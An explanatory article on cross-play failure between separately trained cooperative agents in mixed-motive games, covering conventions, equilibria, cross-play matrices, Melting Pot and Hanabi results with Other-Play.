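# Cross-play failure between independently trained cooperative agents in mixed-motive games

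## Self-play, cross-play and mixed-motive games

Cross-play failure is a loss of cooperation between agents trained in separate runs. In the simplest case, an experimenter runs the same learning algorithm twice on the same two-player game, and each run produces a pair of agents that cooperate well with each other. The experimenter then takes one agent from each pair and has those two play together. Their scores can fall far below what each earned with its original partner, sometimes to the level of no cooperation at all. Testing only the original pairs would not reveal the problem.

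Researchers have studied the effect most thoroughly in common-payoff games, where all players receive the same reward, and much less in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests only partly align. Yet according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive.

### Training runs and the habits they leave

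A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. It can be a short list of probabilities in a very small game, but in larger games it is a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error, making actions that led to high reward more likely.

A training run is one pass through this process, from an arbitrary starting policy to a finished one. Chance affects the network's initial values, the actions the agent tries, and often the game itself. The seed is the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices, so training with the same code on the same game but a new seed proceeds differently. Runs that differ only in seed are the simplest case of independent training, and using a different implementation or algorithm adds further differences.

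Self-play is play between policies that trained together in one run. Cross-play is play between policies from different runs, implementations or algorithms. (Many papers also use "self-play" for a training method in which one learner controls both players.)

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to show why agents trained together develop conventions that other partners don't share. Two players each pull one of ten identical levers without communicating, and they earn a point only if they pull the same one. Suppose that early in one run, the two agents match on the fourth lever slightly more often than on the others. The reward reinforces that choice in both agents until they pull the fourth lever every time. With another seed, the pair may settle on the seventh. Both pairs then have perfect scores, but an agent from the first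 pair will never earn a point with an agent from the second. If runs settle on levers at random, agents from two different runs will match one time in ten, which is no better than if they each chose a lever at random.

The rules of the game do not distinguish the fourth lever from the seventh. Choosing between such options is symmetry breaking, and agents that train together can break symmetries together. Some notation makes the difficulty exact. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the reward that two policies can expect to earn together, and let φ be a relabelling of the levers. Relabelling both policies changes nothing:

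J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂)

Training therefore favors neither pair. Its objective does not include the score of a mixed pair, J(π₁, φ(π₂)), so nothing in training keeps that score high.

Such a pair has learned what is usually called a convention, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate and works only if both partners follow it. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives the example of driving on the right. If all cars do so, they can avoid collisions without knowing where the others are going. Some conventions may be better than others, and an outsider may not recognize them. *NestRL* (2026) describes signalling conventions that can develop while an agent and its training partner adapt to each other. One agent makes a movement that is irrelevant to the task but has a meaning its training partner has learned. A new partner can see the movement but doesn't know what it means.

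Chess and two-player poker largely avoid this problem. As Hammond and colleagues point out, an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game of pure conflict guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so a developer can look for a strong policy without considering who the opponent will be. That guarantee no longer holds once the players have something to gain from each other.

### Four small games

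Two ideas from game theory, Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality, help show what can go wrong. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) describes players as being in equilibrium when their play is "mutually optimal", meaning that no player could gain by changing plans alone. This is a Nash equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. An outcome can have either property without the other.

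In the tables below, one player chooses the row and the other the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first. The coordination game and both versions of Bach or Stravinsky come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021). The first table shows the pure coordination game.

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

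Both matching outcomes are equilibria, both are Pareto optimal, and neither player prefers one to the other. This is a common-payoff game, in effect the lever game with two levers. Separately trained agents can still fail to match, but a single message would prevent this. One player announces a choice and the other follows, and neither has any reason to lie or deviate.

The prisoner's dilemma poses a different difficulty. The payoffs here are those that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) used in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

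| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

Whatever the other player does, a player scores one point more by defecting: 0 instead of -1 against a cooperator, and -2 instead of -3 against a defector. If the game is played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal. Games with this kind of temptation are social dilemmas. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) formally define a social dilemma as a game in which no cooperative policies form an equilibrium, where cooperative policies are those that maximise the sum of the two players' payoffs.

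In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Neither player is tempted to cheat here, because leaving a matching outcome earns nothing, but they disagree over which matching outcome to choose. Announcing a choice no longer resolves this as easily, since each player wants to be the one announcing. Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem when it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players rank them differently. This game at least has an obvious compromise, which is to let a coin toss that both players see decide between the matching outcomes, giving each an expected payoff of 2.5.

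The asymmetric version takes away even that.

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Choosing B together gives the larger total, 5 against 4, but choosing S together gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. A coin toss between them gives the row player 3 on average and the column player 1.5, so the column player could fairly object that it is not a compromise. Welfare functions, which score outcomes for the group as a whole, rank these outcomes differently. Two developers could therefore train agents on different but defensible ideas of fairness, and the agents would earn nothing when paired because they would choose different options.

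Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, place mixed-motive games in the broad middle of a range from pure common interest to pure conflict. There are 144 two-player games with two actions each if only the players' rankings of the outcomes count, and even among these, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

### The Coin Game

Cooperation is a single action in the prisoner's dilemma, but in most real settings it is a pattern of behaviour over time. The Coin Game is a standard small model of this kind of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich called it Coins and used a 5×5 board. A red player and a blue player move around the board, where red and blue coins appear. A player earns one point for stepping onto any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

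In the version that Foerster and colleagues used, one coin of random colour appears at a random position, and the next appears once a player has taken it. If both players take every coin they can, half the coins go to the wrong player. For each coin, the taker then gains one point and the other player loses one on average, so both have an expected score of zero. If each takes only coins of its own colour, every coin adds a point and neither player loses any. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player is tempted to act at the other's expense, because a coin of the wrong colour still earns the taker a point.

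A player also has to judge from a partner's movements whether the partner is cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that a cooperative policy from one pair will also cooperate with the partner from another pair, and the gains will divide in the same way. Cross-play directly tests this assumption. Lerer and Peysakhovich recognised that where it does not hold, agents face the temptation to defect and must also settle how to cooperate and how to split the gains.

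A game can be both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem, as in the Coin Game variant that Stastny and colleagues built. Two coins appear together. The shared coin pays out only if both players step onto it at the same time, and it favours one of them. Only the player of the matching colour can take the other coin. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total payoff, but a player who gains less from it can justify sometimes taking the private coin. This looks much like cheating to a partner trained to maximise the total. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, is a bargaining problem but not a social dilemma.

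### Why repeated games have so many equilibria

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, but endless repetition allows many. Informally, the folk theorem is that if the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could hold them to.

The threat of punishment can sustain cooperation when the game is repeated. Suppose both players follow a rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the present value of one point that arrives a round later. Cooperating forever is worth -1/(1-δ). Defecting now brings 0 in this round and -2 in every later one, which is worth -2δ/(1-δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. Foerster and colleagues set δ at 0.96, well above this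 threshold. Aumann stresses that the threat fails if players care too much about the present, because they will take the immediate gain.

Grim trigger is one such rule. Another is tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, and so are some unequal arrangements. For example, the players may let the column player defect in every tenth round and respond to any other defection by defecting for ever. The row player then averages -1.2 a round and the column player -0.9. Both do better than the -2 of permanent defection, so sufficiently patient players will keep to the arrangement. Strictly speaking, this makes the repeated prisoner's dilemma a bargaining problem as well, because the column player prefers this arrangement while the row player prefers equal cooperation. Researchers seldom treat it as one because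 equal cooperation stands out. Stastny and colleagues describe such games as having a single salient notion of cooperation.

One training run might produce the lopsided arrangement and another grim trigger with equal cooperation. If the column player from the first run is paired with the row player from the second, they cooperate for nine rounds. In the tenth, the column player defects, as its old partner always allowed. The row player responds by defecting for good. That breaks the column player's own rule, so it defects too, and both receive -2 a round from then on, even though each policy was a best response to the partner it trained with.

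Watching the original pairs might have given little warning. Two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round, and so do two tit-for-tat players, so their records are identical even though the two strategies respond differently to a defection. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that equilibrium puts almost no restriction on the behaviour an observer might see over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game.

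The folk theorem establishes which equilibria exist, but not which of them a learning algorithm will find. An algorithm could in principle reach the same equilibrium from every seed, in which case cross-play would go as smoothly as self-play. Experiments are needed to show whether separate runs reach different equilibria.

### Developers who train their systems apart

This problem matters in practice to developers who train systems separately and deploy them where they will meet. Stastny and colleagues imagine two companies that each train a system to negotiate on their behalf and release it without consulting the other. Hu and colleagues consider autonomous vehicles from several manufacturers, which must interact in unfamiliar traffic every day. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether driving systems of different brands could communicate well enough to travel safely in a close convoy.

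In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect such meetings to become more common as organisations' AI agents deal with those of customers, suppliers and partners, some of them unknown in advance. A company that runs every agent in a system can test them all together and change any of them, but it needs other organisations' agreement to do this once their agents are involved. The agents in that report are built on large language models, which learn very differently from the small game-playing networks used in most cross-play research, so results from the Coin Game may not carry over to them.

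Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that agents with the same goal will coordinate better as they improve at communicating and at reasoning about each other. But they warn that more capable agents may reach worse outcomes when their goals conflict.

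## How to read a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix is a table of scores for every pairing of separately trained policies. To make one for a two-player game, an experimenter trains S runs that differ only in seed. Run i produces a policy πᵢ¹ for player 1 and a policy πᵢ² for player 2. The entry in row i and column j is J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²), the average score over many games when run i supplies player 1 and run j supplies player 2.

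Along the diagonal, both policies come from the same run, so the entries are self-play scores. All the other entries are cross-play scores. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the two averages and the gap as follows:

average self-play = (1/S) × Σᵢ J(πᵢ¹, πᵢ²)

average cross-play = 1/(S(S − 1)) × Σᵢ≠ⱼ J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²)

cross-play gap = average self-play − average cross-play

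Any two runs meet twice, once with each of them supplying player 1, and the two scores can differ.

A good first example is the small common-payoff game in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). Each player has three actions. Both receive 2 if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, and -2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third action, both receive 1. Suppose runs 1 and 2 settle on the first action, and runs 3 and 4 on the second.

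| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2 | 2 | -2 | -2 |
| Run 2 | 2 | 2 | -2 | -2 |
| Run 3 | -2 | -2 | 2 | 2 |
| Run 4 | -2 | -2 | 2 | 2 |

Average self-play is 2. Of the twelve off-diagonal entries, four are 2 and eight are -2, so average cross-play is about -0.67 and the gap is about 2.67. The cross-play average hides a split between two blocks of runs, which score as well within their own block as in self-play but fail completely with the other block.

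A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is a good result only if the scores themselves are high. Runs that always chose the third action would score 1 in every cell, so their gap would be zero. They would score lower than the other runs in self-play but higher in cross-play. Policies that act at random also have a gap of zero.

The rows can stand for something other than seeds. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), each row is a different learning algorithm, and most algorithms do clearly better with their own kind than with the others. On one team task, the algorithm VDN scored 19.87 in self-play and averaged 18.09 with other algorithms. Some matrices are almost flat. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports all 25 pairings of five seeds of a driving policy, and cross-play closely matches self-play. A flat matrix can mean that every run found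 the same convention or that the task didn't require one, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

### The first measurements

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) made the first systematic measurement of this kind in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents by independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings. They repeated the training with new seeds, then had every player 1 play 100 episodes with every player 2. Each entry in the resulting tables, which they called joint policy correlation matrices, is the sum of the two players' rewards. They measured the proportional loss as (D − O)/D, where D is the average of the diagonal entries and O is the average of the rest.

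| Game | Map | D | O | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag | small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag | small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag | small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | field | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | merge | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

In all three games, agents move around a grid and see only the area near them, mostly in front. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light, and the agent that was hit jumps to a starting position. Gathering has no beam hits, and agents score by picking up apples, which reappear at a fixed rate. In pathfind, both agents score once each has reached its destination.

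Lanctot and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much coordination each game requires. They suggest that gathering and pathfind show no real loss because they require none, so each agent can ignore what the other has learned. In laser tag, the loss grew with the size of the map, as each agent saw a smaller share of it. The coordination explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a presumption and did not test it separately. Pathfind does show that a shared reward is not enough to produce a gap, since its agents always score together and lost almost nothing with partners they had not trained with.

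Laser tag is not a common-payoff game, because only the tagger scores. Its results are therefore early evidence of cross-play failure outside pure cooperation, but they are hard to interpret. The tagged agent loses no points, so the two agents' summed reward equals the number of tags. On the small4 map, that number fell from about twenty per episode to fewer than six in cross-play. One agent doing well at the other's expense would not by itself lower the sum, since its tags would still count. But the sum does not show whether the remaining tags were split evenly or nearly all went to one agent.

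We can learn little about social dilemmas from the gathering result, because the agents had no fragile cooperation to lose. Without tagging, neither agent can drive the other away from the apples, and apples return at a fixed rate, so an agent that takes fewer does not make more grow.

Lanctot and colleagues also used the matrices to test a remedy. They trained policies in levels, each against a mixture of policies from the levels below, so that no policy could adapt to a single partner. The losses in laser tag fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. On small4, the cross-play score rose from 5.71 to 15.90, while self-play slipped from 20.15 to 18.72. (The averages printed for small3 do not quite match its printed losses. They imply 60.7% before the remedy and 13.1% after it.)

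A proportional loss lets a reader compare games with different scoring, but it works only when scores are positive. If two agents in the prisoner's dilemma each earn -1 with their own partners and -2 with strangers, cooperation has collapsed completely, but (D − O)/D is -100%, which looks like a large gain. The plain gap, D − O, has the right sign, but its size depends on the game's units. Stastny and colleagues use their own normalised score for bargaining games.

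### Miscoordination, exploitation and incompetence

In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same payoff, so one number per pairing is enough. In a mixed-motive game, each pairing has two scores, and adding or averaging them hides who lost. The table below shows two imaginary outcomes for the same pair of runs, A and B, in a game where both players have the same options. Player 1's payoff comes first.

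| Player 1 and player 2 | Miscoordination | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A with B | 1, 1 | 4, -2 |
| B with A | 1, 1 | -2, 4 |
| B with B | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

In both columns, players average 3 in self-play and 1 in cross-play, so the gap is 2. Under miscoordination, both agents lose and would gain from finding a way to match. Under exploitation, A earns more from B than from its own partner, so A's developer has no selfish reason to change it. Making the agents more accommodating might fix miscoordination, but it would probably make exploitation worse for B.

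Separate averages for player 1 and player 2 do not solve this problem. Lanctot and colleagues recommend them for asymmetric games, where they doubt that any single summary works, and the averages do show whether one role loses more than the other. But in the exploitation column, both players average (4 − 2)/2 = 1 against strangers. The difference between runs A and B appears only if the experimenter averages each run's scores across both roles, which gives 4 against strangers for A's agents and −2 for B's.

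Averages taken from a cross-play matrix can hide large differences between pairings. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) compares three methods of opponent shaping, which is learning that takes into account how one's own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. The methods are SHAPER, GS and M-FOS, and the game is a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pairings within a method average 10.91, and pairings between methods average 10.75. These averages are close because high scores in one between-method pairing offset low scores in the other two. When SHAPER met GS, one agent scored 28.61 and the other 20.23, but no agent scored more than 7.32 in any pairing between M-FOS and another method.

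Even when the matrix shows both agents' payoffs, the cause of a failure may be unclear. Two agents can both lose because they follow different arbitrary conventions, or because one takes more than its share and the other retaliates. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the mismatched players, one of which expected to defect every tenth round, ended up with -2 each. Those scores look like miscoordination, but the failure began with an unequal bargain that the new partner had never accepted. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by checking when the scores fall and what each agent did just before.

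Some cross-play scores are low simply because one of the agents plays badly. A run that failed to learn the game will usually have a low score on the diagonal as well as along its row and column. Failed runs can also make the gap look smaller, since a pair that earns nothing together has nothing to lose with strangers. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) runs into this problem with a score for how similar two runs are:

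similarity = [J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)] / [J(πᵢ¹, πᵢ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πⱼ²)]

If two runs score zero both in self-play and in cross-play, the formula divides zero by zero, and the paper sets the similarity to 1 because both runs have failed in the same way. This is sensible for grouping similar agents, but it means that a similarity of 1 does not by itself show successful cooperation. Wolski and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding policies below a minimum self-play score before they calculate any cross-play.

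### How much evidence a matrix contains

A matrix of eight training runs has 56 off-diagonal entries, and each run appears in 14 of them. One unlucky run can therefore lower a quarter of the cross-play scores. A confidence interval that treats the 56 entries as separate experiments will usually be too narrow. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) includes this caution about its own intervals, which are based on 25 combinations of models that share many members.

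Forkel and colleagues propose a different estimate of the error, which they note earlier papers on zero-shot coordination (coordinating with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting) did not use. Wolski and colleagues apply the method by pairing each run with only one other run of the same implementation, so eight runs make four separate pairs. A weak run still lowers the average, but the interval now reflects the small number of runs.

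Clustered scores are another reason to train more runs. Suppose each run settles on one of two conventions with equal probability. Three runs will all settle on the same one a quarter of the time, and the experimenter will then see no gap. With five runs the chance is one in 16, and with eight it is one in 128. Wolski and colleagues trained eight seeds for each implementation, at up to nine hours a seed on one graphics processor, and their cross-play scores formed several clusters.

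*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) reports that average cross-play scores varied greatly between groups of runs with changes in seeds, network design, batch size and even the number of processors running the simulation. Hu and colleagues give a second average for their Hanabi matrices that leaves out the worst model. Comparing it with the full average shows how much one bad run matters, but it cannot replace the full average because a developer would not know in advance which partner to avoid.

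### Changing the implementation as well as the seed

Developers who work separately may write different code from the same description of an algorithm, and a matrix of seeds from a single program does not cover this. Wolski and colleagues measured how much these coding differences matter for Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed for problems like the lever game. Other-Play randomly relabels equivalent options for each player during training, so an arbitrary preference for the fourth lever no longer increases their reward.

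The study trained 22 implementations with eight seeds each, producing 176 policies. The implementations differed in details such as network type and depth, initialization and learning-rate schedule. The study excluded the 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5 and paired the policies from the other 11. Policies from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.89 together (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and policies from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the implementation had no detectable effect beyond that of changing the seed, although the first interval is wide enough to allow a difference of a few tenths of a point.

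The result supports the usual practice of testing seeds alone, but only for a narrow case. Wolski and colleagues used one common-payoff game, Yokai, with one underlying learning algorithm and one coordination method, Other-Play. Other-Play is designed to remove arbitrary choices, so ordinary training might be more sensitive to the code. Forkel and colleagues did find that cross-play depended heavily on one setting, the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training encourages an agent to keep its actions random.

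All 22 implementations also used the same reward, so the study could not detect cross-play failures caused by developers choosing different welfare functions. Similar scores across a matrix of many seeds, or of many versions of one developer's code, would not rule out such failures.

### Melting Pot and its unfamiliar partners

A matrix of seeds tests whether agents trained by the same algorithm with different random seeds are compatible with each other. Melting Pot, a collection of test games from DeepMind, instead tests agents with partners that someone else has prepared. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) builds each test scenario from a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the game world and its rules, and developers may train agents in it as much as they like. The background population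 is a set of bots that the agents being tested, called the focal population, never meet during training.

Focal agents are the majority in resident-mode scenarios and the minority in visitor-mode scenarios. In the game Allelopathic Harvest, berries of one colour ripen faster if players plant more of that colour, but players prefer different colours. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) includes a visitor-mode scenario in which four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. The visitors do best to accept the local convention, even though it favours the bots.

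Another test, universalization, fills every player slot with copies of a single policy. It can expose a population that relies on a fixed division of labour. In a chemistry game where players must keep two reaction cycles going, agents trained with a method called OPRE did well in self-play but badly when all the players were copies of one agent, because some had learned specialised roles that depended on others doing the rest.

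The bots are mostly trained networks, but designers decide how each should behave. For Clean Up, where berries grow only if players clean a river, Leibo and colleagues made a bot that cleans only while others are cleaning. A seed matrix would include such a partner only if the algorithm happened to produce one, which is unlikely. But designers can include only behaviour they have thought of, and bots that represent familiar strategies may not resemble the next developer's agents. Because the two tests use different partners, an agent could pass either one and fail the other.

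Melting Pot revealed failures that self-play had hidden. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and others, called prosocial, on the group's average reward. In versions of Bach or Stravinsky and the stag hunt, a game where cooperation gives the highest reward but is risky, two kinds of prosocial agent matched their selfish counterparts in self-play. With unfamiliar bots, their scores were closer to those of random play. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

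The main score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the focal agents. It doesn't include the bots' reward, so an agent that exploits them can score well. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the bots' average reward and how evenly it is spread. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the total reward of all players would not work as the main score because Melting Pot also includes games of pure conflict, where that total is always zero.

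Rescaled scores can also mislead. Agapiou and colleagues set the worst agent's score to 0 and the best agent's to 1. In Coins, Melting Pot's version of the Coin Game, an agent that acted at random scored so badly that all the trained agents appeared successful, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent bots.

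A public contest in 2023 suggests that pairing agents with unfamiliar partners does not always test cooperation. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, scored 23 teams on 51 hidden scenarios from four mixed-motive games, and eight teams beat the best existing baseline. Some of the leading entries followed hand-written rules. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, estimated each entry's abilities from its results in scenarios that did or did not call for skills such as reciprocity and following conventions. Higher-scoring entries were more likely to do well when a scenario did not call for these skills, and some lower-ranked entries were better at both reciprocity and conventions. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible, though not established, that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

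Melting Pot 2.0 has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and players can have different roles. The contest scenarios joined the public collection in June 2024. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, one of them used the wrong bot and another duplicated an existing scenario. Version 2.4.0 corrected both errors and was still the newest release listed in mid-2026, when it was more than a year old. As of a check in August 2025, Ecosyste.ms dated the last code change to August 1. The team plans to maintain and extend the collection, according to Google DeepMind's *dm-meltingpot* page, but the release history suggests that work on it has slowed.

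Researchers have since applied the approach to agents built on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that kept the resident and visitor modes and first ranked the entries in unfamiliar scenarios. The five best agents then played each other in a cross-play round that decided the winner.

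## Hanabi: failed conventions among agents with the same goal

Most of what researchers know about cross-play failure comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all of another player's cards of one colour or one number. Discarding recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and it scores zero if it loses all three. Otherwise it scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

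### How a hint acquires a private meaning

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to specify the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. If a partner points out a single red card, its owner can infer that the card is probably playable, because the hint would otherwise have little point.

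Training gives some hints meanings that no stranger could guess. Suppose that early in one run, an agent happens to hint "red" slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. The partner gets more reward by playing its newest card after that hint, so training reinforces this response. The response makes the hint more useful, so training reinforces the hint too. Eventually "red" means "play your newest card", whatever the card's colour. In another run, "blue" may acquire this meaning.

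Such a code is hard to change once both agents use it. Bard and colleagues explain that the value of a signal depends on the whole code, including every other situation in which the same signal appears. An agent that tries a new meaning on its own will usually lose points, because its partner still responds to the old one.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much such codes contribute. For each card an agent played, they calculated the exact probability of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference was 1.57 percentage points for agents trained to read hints literally. It rose to 21.68 points for agents four levels up, where each level had learned to interpret the play of the level below, and to 26.16 points for people on a website whose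 community teaches shared conventions. Some of the difference may reflect partners choosing to hint at playable cards, but removing all conventions would still throw away much of what hints can convey.

The agents can also partly make up for losing one convention by relying on others. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked several convention-heavy kinds of play one at a time, the agents' losses added up to only 0.77 points. Blocking them all at once lowered the score by 1.84 points.

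### The 2020 measurements

The cross-play scores that Hu and colleagues published in 2020 are the usual historical reference point. They used the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the best reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. For each variant, they trained 12 models (four network designs with three seeds each) and had every pair play 10,000 two-player games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
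|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

SAD agents scored close to perfect with the partners they trained with and almost nothing with other agents. In one failure that Hu and colleagues traced, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Discarding would have recovered a hint token, whereas playing an unsuitable card loses the team a life.

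The 12 models differed in design as well as seed, which seems to have made the collapse worse. Hu and colleagues took a model from earlier work on SAD for a test with human players. It scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with models that differed from it only in seed. The comparison is rough because they had picked the model for its high cross-play score, and the earlier work included a variant with the auxiliary task, which raises cross-play scores by itself. Network design also mattered when they added Other-Play. The simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, and scores fell as the networks became more complicated.

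Changing only the random seed can make cross-play scores collapse. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) trained agents with independent PPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent learns from its own observations. The agents averaged 24.04 in self-play but 4.02 in cross-play, where the median score was only 0.12. *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation* (2023) reports that in early Hanabi tests, separately trained ACHA agents failed together, while separately trained Rainbow agents got decent scores. Yet Rainbow agents failed with partners that followed hand-written rules.

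### The chance that two runs match

The lever game shows how often separate runs should be expected to agree. If a fraction pₖ of runs settles on convention k, two runs drawn independently follow the same one with probability

P(match) = Σₖ pₖ²

With ten identical levers and no bias towards any of them, the probability of a match is 10 × (1/10)², or one in ten. An uneven split raises this probability. If 70% of runs settle on one convention and 15% on each of two others, it is 0.535, so nearly half of all pairings still fail.

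In a small matrix, the observed share of matches can differ from this figure, which assumes two independent draws. In the earlier four-run example, the formula gives 0.5, but only a third of the off-diagonal pairings match because each run shares its convention with just one of the other three.

Coordination is harder in games that require many conventions. If cooperation depended on ten independent conventions, and two training runs matched on each with probability 0.9, they would match on all ten only 35% of the time. Hanabi's conventions depend on one another, so the calculation doesn't apply directly, but it shows how two fairly similar policies can still fail together.

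Hu and colleagues then changed the payoff of one lever. Nine levers still pay 1 point when both players choose the same one, but the tenth pays 0.9. Training for the highest self-play score settles on one of the nine, since each pays more. Two agents trained this way in separate runs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Two agents that choose the 0.9 lever earn 0.9 every time, and they can both settle on it without having met because it is the only lever with a different payoff.

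### Other-Play

Other-Play changes the training objective so that the 0.9 lever becomes the best choice. Let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the rules of the game unchanged. Ordinary training maximises J(π₁, π₂), the score of two policies that learn together. Other-Play instead maximises the average score when the partner's labels are shuffled:

J_OP(π) = E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂)), with φ drawn at random from Φ

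A pair that always pulls the fourth lever earns 1 under the ordinary objective. Other-Play shuffles the labels of the nine 1-point levers for one partner, who is then equally likely to pull any of them, so the pair earns 1/9 on average. Relabelling can't exchange the 0.9 lever with the others because that would change the payoffs, so a pair that chooses it still earns 0.9.

The general argument takes two steps. First, applying the same relabelling φ₁ to both players never changes their score, so J(π₁, φ(π₂)) equals J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ(π₂))). Second, if φ and φ₁ are both random, then φ₁ followed by φ's shuffle is just another random relabelling, independent of φ₁. Therefore

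J_OP(π) = E J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)), with φ₁ and φ₂ drawn independently

Other-Play trains agents to maximize the score of two players whose labels have been shuffled separately, as if each had broken the game's symmetries without the other. Hu and colleagues prove that if one developer uses Other-Play, another can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that no learning rule can tell symmetric options apart, so names such as "red" carry no information.

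In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways to permute the five colours. In every training game, each agent sees the colours through its own random permutation. One agent's red may be the other's green, so a code that relies on a particular colour stops working. Training this way raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and lowered its self-play score by only 0.04 points.

The auxiliary task alone scored slightly higher, at 17.65. It trains an agent to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. Hu and colleagues think this makes the agent act on literal information and confident predictions. Combining the two methods gave a score of 22.07.

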